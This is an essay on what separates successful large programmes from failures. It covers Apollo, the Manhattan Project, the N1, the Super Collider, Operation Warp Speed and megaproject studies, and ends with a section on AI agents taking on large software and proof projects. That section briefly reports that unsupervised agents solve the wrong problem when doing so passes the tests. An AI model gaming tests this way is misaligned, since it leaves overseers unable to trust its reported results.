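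In June 1961 a NASA committee under Bruce Lundin calculated that lunar orbit rendezvous might halve the mass that had to leave Earth for the Moon, so one rocket could replace two or three. The committee still recommended joining payloads in Earth orbit, partly because a failed rendezvous at the Moon would strand the crew. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center, kept arguing for the lunar method in letters to Robert Seamans, NASA's associate administrator, who ordered more study. NASA adopted it in 1962 over the objections of Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner.

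Unlike the managers of the Manhattan Project, NASA compared rival routes on paper and built only one. That was cheaper, but it made the whole programme depend on a manoeuvre nobody had yet performed. GAO now criticises weapons programmes for this kind of commitment.

NASA reduced the risk by rehearsing in orbit and surveying the Moon beforehand. Gemini, a two-person spacecraft, flew its first crew in March 1965, and that December Gemini 6 and 7 met in orbit. Later crews practised docking. Gemini cost $1.3 billion, about 5% of the $28 billion total. Robotic probes, which cost another $0.9 billion, mapped the Moon and showed that its surface would support a lander, which some scientists had doubted. But the rehearsals came so late that if Gemini had shown rendezvous to be impractical, NASA would have had to redesign hardware that its contractors had been working on for three years.

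### Testing the whole rocket at once

In autumn 1962 Brainerd Holmes, who ran human spaceflight at NASA, wanted more than $400 million extra for Apollo because he thought the schedule would slip without it. Webb refused to ask Congress for the money or to take it from NASA's science programmes. In October he had written to Kennedy that another $427 million might bring the landing forward from late 1967 to mid-1967. Reaching late 1966 would take about $1.7 billion more over two years, and Webb warned that this date didn't rest on detailed plans.

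Holmes resigned in June 1963. His successor, George Mueller, ordered a review and found that Holmes had been right about the schedule. According to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*, Mueller calculated that at the current pace the first landing might not happen until 1971. He responded by changing the tests instead of asking for more money.

Engineers usually tested a new rocket in steps, flying the first stage with dummy stages on top, then adding a working second stage, then a third. Mueller decided to fly the complete Saturn V, with every stage working, from the first launch. This "all-up" testing cut the planned uncrewed flights from six to three, and NASA flew only two. He also dropped all crewed flights on the smaller Saturn I.

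All-up testing should take fewer flights if the stages are already fairly reliable. Suppose each of three stages has an independent 80% chance of working on any flight. Engineers who repeat each step until it succeeds will need an average of 1.25 flights for the first stage alone, about 1.6 for the first two together and about 2.0 for all three, or about 4.8 in total. Engineers who start with the complete rocket will need only about 2.0. The calculation assumes that engineers learn nothing from early flights that improves later ones, so all-up testing makes sense only if ground tests have already found most of the faults. NASA had built a site in Mississippi to fire the huge stages on the ground.

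The first Saturn V flew well in November 1967. On the second flight, in April 1968, the rocket shook violently, two second-stage engines stopped early and the third stage failed to restart. Engineers found and corrected the causes, and NASA put a crew on the third flight. The original plan included four more uncrewed flights first, so Mueller accepted a real risk to the astronauts to save time.

Mueller also changed who was in charge of Apollo. Seamans recalls in his autobiography, *Aiming at Targets* (1996), that about 20 people had reported to him, and that programme managers had to bargain with the directors of NASA's centres to get work done. In November 1963 NASA gave Apollo a central office with its own groups for systems, testing and quality, each with a counterpart at the three main spaceflight centres. Mueller brought in Samuel Phillips, an Air Force general who had managed the Minuteman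 missile programme, to run the office. Staff in Houston could now take a problem with a test straight to the people responsible for testing across the whole programme. The centre directors lost some of their access to NASA's leaders, and staff complained that Mueller, who worked seven days a week, pushed them too hard.

### The fire

On 27 January 1967 a fire in an Apollo capsule on the launch pad killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee, who were rehearsing a countdown. Pure oxygen filled the cabin at slightly above atmospheric pressure, so ordinary materials burned fiercely. The hatch opened inwards, and Seamans says the rising pressure held it shut with a force of four tons.

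The hatch had seemed safer to designers, who wanted one that couldn't open by accident because Grissom had nearly drowned when his capsule's hatch blew off in the sea after his first spaceflight in 1961.

President Johnson let NASA run its own investigation of the fire, although his science advisers wanted a presidential commission. Seamans notes that such commissions often take more than a year, while NASA's review board took slightly over two months. The internal review was faster but less independent, and Seamans thought Webb was too secretive with Congress during it. The board still wrote a severe report. It suspected an electrical fault, though it couldn't identify the exact source of the fire, and it criticised the wiring, the flammable materials and the lack of emergency preparations. NASA hadn't classed the rehearsal as hazardous because the rocket contained no fuel.

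Schedule pressure explains part of this. North American Aviation had delivered the capsule with 113 significant changes unfinished, and engineers ordered 623 more after it arrived. Phillips had sent the company a harsh review of its delays, costs and workmanship in December 1965, more than a year before the fire. But haste doesn't explain the use of pure oxygen. People had probably stopped worrying about it because Mercury and Gemini had used it on 16 crewed flights without a fire.

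Engineers replaced much of the flammable material, protected the wiring and designed a hatch that opened outwards in seconds. On the launch pad, they filled the cabin with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen. The first crewed flight slipped by about 20 months, from February 1967 to October 1968.

The landing slipped much less, by about eight months from the late 1968 date NASA had expected before the fire. Tests of the Saturn V could continue while engineers rebuilt the capsule, and the lander wasn't ready either. According to NASA's account, the fire delayed the overall schedule by more than a year, but the lander set the final date. Both can be true if problems with the lander would have caused much of the same delay. NASA would have missed a 1967 deadline even without the fire.

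### Sending Apollo 8 without a lander

The lander was late partly because NASA couldn't order a separate lander until it had settled on lunar orbit rendezvous as its route. NASA picked a company to build the main spacecraft in November 1961 and one to build the lander a year later.

By summer 1968 the lander was holding up the next step, a test with a crew in Earth orbit. Low, who now managed the Apollo spacecraft, proposed sending the main ship around the Moon without it. Apollo 8 did this in December 1968, on the first Saturn V to carry people. It tested navigation, communications and the engine burns into and out of lunar orbit without waiting for the lander. Apollo 9 tested the lander near Earth in March 1969, Apollo 10 flew it close to the Moon's surface in May, and Apollo 11 landed in July.

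The new order saved time but removed a safeguard. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in 1970, the crew survived by using the lander's engine and oxygen. The same failure on Apollo 8, which carried no lander, would almost certainly have killed its crew.

NASA could rearrange flights like this because the goal was simple and stayed fixed. Keeping it fixed took political effort. Kennedy told Webb in November 1962 that he was "not that interested in space" and wanted to beat the Soviet Union, yet he twice proposed going to the Moon together with the Soviets. The Space Review reports that in 1966 Johnson's budget director, Charles Schultze, recommended delaying the landing until the 1970s, and that in 1967 he suggested abandoning the goal. Johnson rejected the cuts proposed in 1966. Webb repeatedly told Congress that even a small cut would put the date out of reach, which was a useful exaggeration,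 since he had turned down extra money for Apollo himself.

### How much money explains

Money is the obvious alternative explanation for Apollo's success. At its peak, the programme took 32% of all federal spending on research and development. In *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, Dreier (2026) estimates that Apollo cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars up to the first landing. Artemis, NASA's current Moon programme, should have spent about $105 billion by its planned first landing in 2028, or 36% as much. Apollo's funding grew tenfold in its first few years and peaked at roughly $42 billion a year, while Artemis has averaged about $6 billion. NASA's own staff grew from about 10,000 in 1960 to nearly 35,000 in 1964. It now has about 14,000, after losing roughly a fifth of its workforce in 2025.

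At $6 billion a year, Artemis would spend only $66 billion in the 11 years to 2028, so the $105 billion implies much higher spending in the last few years. Dreier counts from 2017, which leaves out earlier work on the Orion capsule and its rocket. He also points out that Artemis can use launch sites and a commercial space industry that Apollo didn't have.

Even so, the gap is large enough to explain a good deal. Dreier stresses the timing of the money as well as the amount, because an early surge lets engineers work on the hard problems at the same time rather than one after another. Artemis's budget stayed roughly flat for most of its life, whatever problems it had. If it lands people on the Moon in 2028, it will have taken about 11 years, compared with Apollo's eight.

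Apollo's history suggests that extra money could speed up the programme only so far. According to NASA's account of the 1962 dispute, no increase in funding would have produced the lander sooner, because its designers had basic technical problems to solve. Nobody can test that claim, but the 1963 review is better evidence, because the programme was already well funded and was still heading for a landing in 1971 until Mueller changed the tests. Money made it possible to build everything at once, but choosing the lighter route and cutting the number of test flights were separate decisions. Comparing Apollo with Artemis can't properly separate the effects of funding from those of such decisions, especially since Artemis has also changed its plans and aims for longer stays on the Moon.

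### What Apollo left undone

Six crews landed between 1969 and 1972. NASA cancelled the last three planned landings in 1970, and it launched only 13 of the 15 Saturn V rockets it had bought. The cancelled landings would have been cheap compared with what the country had already spent. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts Apollo's total at $309 billion in 2025 dollars, or $338 billion with Gemini and the probes. The country had spent $290 billion by the first landing, which leaves between $19 billion and $48 billion for the six later Moon flights, depending on whether the $290 billion includes Gemini and the probes. Each of those flights therefore added only about $3 billion to $8 billion.

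Whether Apollo counts as a failure depends on whose goal one uses. Kennedy wanted to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon, and six landings were more than he had asked for. Webb had told him in 1962 that the aim was to be pre-eminent in space and that a landing alone wouldn't achieve it. Webb later said that NASA was "building permanently". But spending on Apollo peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, and once the United States had won the race, there was no comparable reason to pay for what came next. NASA's 1973 budget proposal stated that Apollo had met its objectives and needed no more money. The space centres in Florida, Texas and Mississippi survived, and Artemis uses them, but nobody has landed on the Moon since December 1972.

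## Checking a plan for the conditions that separate success from failure

The Manhattan Project and Apollo both had a great deal of money, an urgent goal and a forceful manager, but studying successes alone can't show whether these things made them succeed. Suppose 80% of ambitious programmes have a forceful manager, and this makes no difference to the result. Then 80% of the successes will have one, and anyone who studies only successes will conclude that forceful managers matter. A fairer test compares the successes with programmes that had similar ambitions or resources and failed.

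### Three failures and another success

Germany's atomic programme had a head start, talented scientists and several reactor designs, but little money and nobody in charge of the whole. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938, and the next year the army organised a research programme that included Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists. Rival groups worked on different designs and competed for the same small stocks of uranium and heavy water. In early 1942 the army decided that a bomb couldn't be ready in time to affect the war, and gave up control of the work. The programme probably cost about a thousandth as much as the Manhattan Project, and its scientists never achieved a chain reaction.

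The N1 was the rocket meant to take Soviet cosmonauts to the Moon. Its chief designer, Sergei Korolev, had launched the first satellite and the first person into space. But the government approved a landing only in August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech, and split the money between Korolev and rival designers. Korolev died in 1966. His engineers flew the complete rocket from the first launch, as NASA did, but they had no stand like NASA's on which to fire the whole first stage, which in the N1 had 30 engines. They also couldn't test every engine they flew, because firing one made it unusable, so they tested a few from each batch. All four launches between 1969 and 1972 failed, and work stopped in 1974.

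The Superconducting Super Collider was to be an 87-kilometre ring under Texas in which physicists would smash protons together. President Reagan approved it in 1987 at an estimated $4.4 billion. The designers later decided that the magnets needed a wider opening for the beam, which added to the cost, and by 1993 estimates exceeded $11 billion. Congress cancelled the project that October, after the government had spent about $2 billion and dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel. The collider had lost political support as its cost rose, the Cold War ended and foreign partners offered less than planned. Technology wasn't the main problem, since a string of the magnets had passed a test the year before.

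Operation Warp Speed, which the US government announced in May 2020, aimed to produce 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine and have the first ones ready by January 2021. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), officials backed six vaccines based on three technologies, so that a problem with one wouldn't stop the rest. Companies started large-scale manufacturing while trials were still running, and the government carried much of the financial risk. Regulators authorised two of the vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus.

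Backing six vaccines greatly improved the odds that at least one would succeed. *From Bench to the Clinic*, a review of vaccine research, cites an analysis in which about a third of the infectious-disease vaccines that entered human trials reached the public. If that rate applied to each of the six and their results were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 91%. If vaccines based on the same technology always succeeded or failed together, the six would amount to three attempts, and the chance would fall to 70%.

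Warp Speed missed its production target. Its chief adviser had promised a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, which BioCentury calls too optimistic by an order of magnitude. The programme also deserves only part of the credit for the vaccines, because Pfizer, which made the first one regulators authorised, accepted a large advance order but no American development money.

| Programme | Several routes | Early tests of risky parts | Steady money | Clear overall authority |
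|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Apollo | On paper only | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Operation Warp Speed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| German bomb effort | Yes, but small | Yes, but small | No | No |
| N1 | Yes, under rivals | No | No | No |
| Super Collider | No | Yes | No | Partly |

Money and authority separate the successes from the failures most clearly. The Germans and Soviets also had several routes, but they lacked someone who could fund the routes properly and combine them, as Groves did with the enrichment plants. All six programmes had excellent people, so that doesn't explain the difference.

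Six hand-picked cases are too few to prove much. Steady funding may also be partly a result of success, since governments keep paying for programmes that seem to be working. The German army, by contrast, cut back its effort because it doubted that a bomb was possible in time. Larger sets of projects give better evidence on most of the conditions.

### Building from many small units

On average, solar farms cost about what their planners expected, while nuclear plants cost about twice what their planners expected. *Four Ways to Scale Up* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) identifies modularity and speed as the keys to making a venture bigger.

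Splitting a project into many small units keeps most failures small. Suppose a £1 billion plant has a 10% chance of costing three times its estimate. The average cost of such plants is £1.2 billion, but one sponsor in ten pays £3 billion. If the sponsor instead builds 100 units at £10 million each, and each has an independent 10% chance of tripling in cost, the average total is still £1.2 billion, but the total will almost always be between £1.0 and £1.4 billion. This protection disappears if all 100 units share a design fault.

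Small units also give builders more practice. Engineers often assume that a unit's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles. At 6%, the eighth unit would cost 17% less than the first, and the thousandth 46% less. A wind company may install thousands of turbines, but few utilities will ever build eight reactors.

The third advantage is that a half-finished solar farm can sell electricity, so a developer who runs out of money halfway still has a working plant of half the planned size. Flyvbjerg (2021) points out in *Make Mega Projects More Modular* that a reactor that is 95% complete is of no use.

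Madrid applied this approach to its metro between 1995 and 2003. A book extract in Big Think says planners used one simple design for all 76 new stations and avoided new technology. They also calculated that one boring machine and its crew could typically dig three to six kilometres of tunnel in 200 to 400 days, and divided the tunnels into sections of that length so that several crews could work at once.

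Finishing sooner also leaves less time for outside shocks to occur. Saïd Business School, where Flyvbjerg taught, gives the example of a once-in-a-century pandemic. A project that takes 10 to 15 years has a 10–15% chance of encountering one, compared with about 3% for a three-year project.

A project doesn't have to be modular to succeed. Construction Briefing's *Megaprojects* reports that Flyvbjerg's own favourite examples include Heathrow's Terminal 5 and the Guggenheim Museum in Bilbao. Both finished on time and on budget, though the museum's design is far from standard. Solar farms are also simpler than reactors and use proven equipment, so modularity can't fully explain their record. But the gap between solar and nuclear overruns is large, and it is easy to see why small units should help.

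### Why repetition didn't make American reactors cheaper

Nuclear power is a good test of whether repetition alone lowers costs, because American utilities built several reactor designs many times. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined the costs of 107 American plants. Across the industry, costs more than doubled each time total capacity doubled. One set of international guidelines assumes instead that a design's cost falls by 6% with each doubling once builders have installed 8 gigawatts of it.

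An industry average could hide improvement within individual designs, so the researchers looked separately at the four designs that had passed 8 gigawatts. Costs rose in all four, and in three the first plant was the cheapest.

Most of the increase in cost came from work around the reactor. For one standard design, indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72% of the rise in cost between 1976 and 1987. Workers from that period said in interviews they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because they lacked materials or tools, work areas were crowded, or crews got in one another's way. Safety rules were also changing, so builders had to redo work and document more of it. For the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around a reactor, the researchers attribute about 30% of the rise in direct costs between 1976 and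 2017 to safety checks that interrupted work on site.

Moving work to a factory helps only if it leaves much less to do on site. Builders used prefabricated steel modules at two recent nuclear plants, Vogtle in Georgia and another in South Carolina, but crews still had to weld, pipe, wire and inspect them on site. They also placed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed. The owners abandoned the South Carolina plant in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

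Eash-Gates and colleagues acknowledge that plants with the same reactor weren't identical. Their study therefore shows what happened when utilities repeated a reactor model while the sites, rules and much of the rest of the plant varied. An earlier study they cite, by Berthélemy and Rangel, found that standardisation reduced costs in the United States and France. So the American record shows that repeating a reactor model doesn't automatically lower costs, but fuller standardisation might.

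China's record looks much better. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) found that nuclear construction costs there had halved by the early 2000s and have since stayed roughly level. American costs rose about tenfold between the 1960s and the 2000s, and French costs at least doubled. Chinese reactors take five to six years to build, about half as long as in France or the United States. Liu and colleagues credit domestic suppliers, stable rules, state support and good site management. South Korea built up its own suppliers in a similar way, and its costs also fell.

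This is weaker evidence for learning by repetition than it appears. The main saving in China came from replacing imported parts, some of which cost twice as much as Chinese ones. Costs then stayed level while the country built most of its 58 reactors. Practice may have offset other increases, but it didn't make reactors noticeably cheaper. Eash-Gates and colleagues also warn that independently verified costs from China and South Korea are largely missing. If the figures are right, the most likely lesson is that repetition prevents cost increases when suppliers and rules also stay stable.

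### Proven technology

Some of the best evidence on new technology comes from chemical, oil and mineral plants. In *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, a study for the research institute RAND, Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) studied 44 such plants, most of which used new processes. The more of a plant's cost went on technology that nobody had used commercially, the further its estimates tended to fall below the final cost (correlation −0.53). More than half the plants missed their production goals in the second six months after startup.

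GAO's findings on weapons programs that began with immature technology support the same conclusion. *Understanding the Outcomes of Mega-Projects* (Merrow, McDonnell and Arguden, 1988), a later RAND study of very large civilian projects, advised sponsors to ask whether a project needs new technology to serve its purpose.

New technology makes estimates unreliable, but a sponsor with other options can still benefit from trying it, as happened with Warp Speed. The first two vaccines to win authorisation both used messenger RNA, which no licensed vaccine had used before. Sanofi and GSK's vaccine used a proven technology, but it was the only one of the programme's six candidates that hadn't begun its final large trial by January 2021.

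### Preparation before building

The RAND study also measured how much estimates improved as engineers defined a project in more detail. The earliest estimates, from the research stage, averaged 49% of the final cost, which implies an overrun of 104%. The most detailed estimates, made after the engineering was complete, averaged 93%, an overrun of about 8%. These figures exclude the effects of inflation, new regulations, bad weather and changes of scope, which together explained only about a quarter of the underestimation.

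This shows that preparation makes estimates more accurate, which is slightly different from making projects go better. The best-known evidence that preparation improves projects comes from Edward Merrow, who led the RAND study and later founded Independent Project Analysis. The firm sells evaluations and advice to companies planning large projects, so it profits if they believe in preparation, and its data are private.

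Merrow (2011), in *Industrial Megaprojects*, draws on more than 300 projects in industries such as oil, chemicals and mining, 65% of which failed to meet their business objectives. Oil and gas production did worst, with a success rate that Merrow puts at 22% in *Oil and Gas Industry Megaprojects*, compared with about 50% elsewhere. He counts a project as successful if it came reasonably close to its promises on cost, schedule and production. In *Walking To Run in Megaproject Execution*, published in JPT, he reports that more than 60% of the best-prepared oil and gas megaprojects succeeded.

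Merrow estimates that thorough preparation takes 3–5% of a project's cost. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much of the difference in success rates it causes. The failed oil and gas projects ran over budget by an average of 33%. If preparation caused the whole difference, raising the success rate from 22% to 60%, it would prevent such an overrun in 38 of every 100 projects and save an average of about 12.5% of a project's cost. Even at 5%, preparation would pay for itself if it caused two fifths of the difference.

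Good preparation may not cause all of the difference in success rates. Companies that prepare carefully probably also build carefully, and simple projects are easier to prepare. Project Production Institute's *The Limitations of Capital Project Benchmarking* objects that Merrow's correlations don't prove cause, and that results are still poor after 30 years of such advice. The institute promotes a rival method, so it has an interest in the argument. Results could also be poor because companies ignored the advice. Only 22% of all the oil and gas projects succeeded, so at most about 37% of them can have had preparation good enough for a 60% success rate.

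The Manhattan Project succeeded without this kind of preparation, because Groves paid for extra plants instead of waiting for better figures.

### Spare money and time

Evidence for holding reserves comes mostly from individual cases. Webb's high estimate gave Apollo more room than its engineers' figures would have. But a reserve doesn't prevent cancellation once a project's sponsors lose interest, as the Super Collider's did, and managers may simply spend it. Merrow describes an oil company whose chief executive berated managers for going over budget. The managers then hid reserves in their estimates, and the firm's engineering department put most of its effort into looking for them.

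Merrow blames schedule pressure for more failed megaprojects than any other single factor. Managers in a hurry can't make a shipyard work much faster, so they usually cut time from surveys and design. In his oil and gas data, poorly prepared projects took 15% longer to build than fully prepared ones. The Project Production Institute disputes his view of what makes a schedule realistic, arguing that an industry's average time includes a lot of waste, so a faster schedule can be reasonable. Warp Speed partly supports the institute's view, because it saved time by overlapping steps instead of skipping the trials, although this cost a great deal of money.

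### Early feedback, stable goals and clear authority

GAO's 2026 report on weapons buying describes programmes that "fail slow" because the Pentagon keeps paying for work that has stalled. It contrasts them with leading companies, which regularly reconsider whether a product is worth pursuing and invest more only as it shows progress. This comparison has the weakness described at the start of this section, because GAO looked at leading companies, and others may have worked the same way and failed. Feedback also helps only if someone is willing to act on it. For example, the board in charge of Queensland's hospital payroll system switched it on despite a warning from the test manager.

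Goals can be incompatible from the start. Merrow describes a team in Alberta whose managers wanted an oil development to beat the records for lowest capital cost per barrel and smallest carbon footprint, each by about 25%. He had no idea how anyone could do both. The Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Why do we as an industry do so poorly* also links failure to unclear objectives.

People with authority can settle such conflicts quickly. *Maintaining Warp Speed*, a paper on preparing for future epidemics, reports that the leader responsible for each product could make decisions and release money fast. Companies preferred this to the government's usual fragmented system.

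But authority does damage when it is used to pursue a bad goal. At one oil company, the chief executive mentioned to investors a start date for production from a group of deepwater fields that the project staff thought impossible. According to Merrow, an ambitious vice president then set out to deliver the fields in 70% of the usual time at 70% of the usual cost. The fields went billions of dollars over budget, and the most important one was four years late.

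### Experienced teams

Flyvbjerg recommends hiring people who have built the same kind of thing before. He was an expert witness in a case about a hydroelectric dam that went badly wrong. The owner had hired a team from the oil and gas industry because it couldn't find dam builders. The team's inexperience with dams is a plausible cause, but this is a single case, and dams often go wrong anyway.

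A leader's general experience seems to be a poor guide to whether a complex project will succeed. IPA, Merrow's firm, studied more than 100 directors of complex projects and found that success on simpler projects did not predict success on complex ones well. Korolev had about the best record in the world when he began the N1, which failed. Experience probably helps most when the new project closely resembles the old ones, which is rarely true of the most ambitious plans.

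### Removing uncertainty or paying for alternatives

Merrow tells sponsors to finish their preparation before they build, while Groves built first and sorted out the problems later. Both can be right, because planners can deal with uncertainty in two ways. Madrid's metro planners removed most of it beforehand by using simple designs and proven technology. The Manhattan Project and Warp Speed accepted it and paid for alternatives. Apollo mostly took Madrid's approach, choosing one route and then rehearsing the difficult parts, though it did so while the hardware was already under construction.

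Pursuing several alternatives at once mainly saves time. Suppose a sponsor has three possible routes, each of which costs £1 billion, takes two years and has an independent one in three chance of working. Trying all three at once costs £3 billion and takes two years. Trying them one at a time and stopping at the first success costs an average of £2.1 billion but can take six years. The chance of success is 70% either way. The extra £0.9 billion would easily be worth spending in a pandemic or a war, but rarely on a railway.

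The choice also depends on whether study can answer the question. Engineers can survey the ground under a railway before anyone signs a contract, but only a trial could show whether a vaccine worked. Even when study can't answer the question, a sponsor can limit how much it commits. Merrow thinks a company should know a project's likely cost with fair confidence after spending about 1% of it, and that a company unwilling to risk that 1% shouldn't start.

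The most dangerous plan commits a large sum to one uncertain approach without first testing it or paying for a backup. The N1 program did this with the rocket's first stage, and the Sentinel program did it with its plan to reuse old missile silos.

### The checklist

In the table, "well supported" means data from many projects support the condition and there is a clear reason why it should help. "Plausible" means the evidence is mostly case histories, or the condition's effect is hard to separate from other causes. "Weak" means the evidence is thin or conflicting. The evidence for the well-supported conditions is mostly about keeping to estimates, while the evidence for alternatives and clear authority comes mainly from programmes that reached their goals at a high price.

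| Condition | Evidence | What to look for in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Many small units | Well supported | Each unit works alone, and crews have little left to do on site |
| Repeating a large design | Weak | Suppliers, rules and the whole plant stay the same, as well as the core design |
| Proven technology | Well supported | Every essential part has worked in realistic use, or has a back-up |
| Thorough preparation | Well supported | The site surveys and design are complete before the main commitment |
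| Reserves of money | Plausible | The reserve comes from the record of similar projects, and someone independent controls it |
| Reserves of time | Plausible | The deadline comes from the work, not from an announcement |
| Early, clear feedback | Plausible | The riskiest part faces a test early, and a failed test stops the spending |
| Stable goals and clear authority | Plausible | The goals are compatible, and one person can settle disputes between teams |
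| Experienced team | Weak | The leaders have finished something of the same kind and difficulty |
| Several routes at once | Plausible | The routes can fail independently, and someone can combine or drop them |

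## What AI systems have done when given large projects

AI agents have a much shorter record on large projects than railway builders do. Most of it dates from 2026 and concerns software or mathematics, where an agent can do all its work on a computer. Much of it comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has more reason to write up its successes than its failures. This record is therefore better evidence of what agents can do than of how often they succeed.

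### Sixteen agents write a compiler

In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 AI agents to write a compiler for the C programming language from scratch. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions a processor can run, and Carlini wanted this one to compile the Linux operating system. He reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, and that the model use cost just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working Linux for three families of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most standard test suites.

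No agent was in charge of the others. Each one picked a task, claimed it by writing a small file that the others could see, merged its changes into the shared code and started again. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, because an unsupervised agent will solve the wrong problem if doing so passes the tests.

This worked well while there were hundreds of separate tests to pass, since each agent could work on a different failure. But compiling Linux was a single huge task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so 16 were no better than one. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the Linux files and giving the agents' compiler only the rest. If the result failed to run, the fault lay in the files the agents' compiler had handled, and different agents could search different files. This split the task into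 many small ones, but it required a finished compiler, and a project to build the first of something, such as the first atomic bomb, has no working version to take parts from.

The compiler has serious faults. Its code is less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. It also needs GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because its own output for that stage is more than 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Carlini tried hard to fix several such faults but only partly succeeded, because new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked. Chris Lattner, who has built widely used compilers, reviewed the code. The programmer Simon Willison quotes him as saying that it resembles a competent textbook implementation, of the kind a strong undergraduate team might produce.

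The $20,000 excludes Carlini's time and his earlier attempts at the same project with previous Claude models. The best of those models wrote a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. Carlini also set no budget or deadline that the run could miss, so it has no overrun to compare with those of other IT projects. The only one of the four tests that applies is whether the run reached its goal, which it did with some help from GCC.

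### Proofs that a computer can check

Tests can only show that a program works on the inputs someone tried. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has some property, and a program called a proof checker confirms every step. Formal verification used to be very slow. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code.

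In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that such proofs, once impractical for ordinary software because they took years of expert work, are now practical.

The libraries already came with fuzz tests, which are small programs that run a library on many random inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes how the project automatically converted these tests into mathematical statements. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the test program crash. The proofs total about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 per program, which suggests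 around 300 programs. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes for them. A bug that can make a program crash has to be fixed before the proof can succeed.

Comparing the 123 libraries with seL4's 20 person-years doesn't give a meaningful speed-up, because the two projects proved different things. The seL4 proof shows that the code does what its specification says it should. The new proofs show that particular test programs don't crash with a memory error, and a library could meet that standard and still return wrong answers. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) notes more generally that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. Tolmach and Klaus work for a firm that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still needed, but they are right that choosing what to prove matters more as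 proofs take less work.

Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* project translated material from one proof language to another. The company says people define once how to generate the specifications, and AI agents can then complete any number of tasks without further supervision. It puts the gain over manual verification at 350 times.

Mathematicians had chosen the goal of another Anthropic project. Andrew Wiles published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, and since 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led an effort to write the proof in a form a computer can check. Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted to see whether Claude could make progress on this. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude finished the job in 11 days, largely on its own, with 13 million lines of proof and 29,500 intermediate theorems. By November a newer model had done it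 in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That is about a ninth of the time, though Claude's first version was public by then and may have made the second easier.

Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that writing machine-checked proofs suits AI well because it hardly matters if a model writes nonsense. The checker rejects any invalid proof, and the agent has to try again.

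### Work that people have to check

When software can't determine whether work is good, human review becomes the bottleneck. Google engineers left the company's Gemini 4 Argon model running unattended for 11 hours overnight to speed up a 205,000-line program, with nearly 17,000 tests to catch mistakes. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) reports that the engineers then accepted two of the model's optimisations and rejected four. The accepted changes cut one kind of preparation time by about 40% in long sessions, but the run was useful only because someone read all six proposals in the morning.

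An AI system can produce more results than people can review. Anthropic had its Claude Mythos Preview model search 281 open-source projects for security flaws, and it found 23,019 possible ones. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that by 22 May outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of these and confirmed 91% of them as real. Only 97 fixes had reached the projects. The search was fast and mostly accurate, but more searching would have added little until there were more people to review and fix the flaws.

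Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The 88% doesn't measure how much work the humans did, since a single sentence of guidance might count. Still, only about one change in eight went through without any human help, and a code change is usually much smaller than a project.

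Other organisations have tried agents on their own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its office. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of an employee.

### How long a task agents can complete

The Remote Labor Index measures something closer to ordinary commercial work. Agents attempt real freelance projects, and reviewers judge whether each result is at least as good as the one a human professional delivered. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic, about twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is very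 fast progress, but a client who gave the best agent every project would still get work worse than a professional's on nearly six in ten, and would have to inspect all of them to find out which.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would take, so an agent with a ten-hour horizon may need only one hour to do a ten-hour task.

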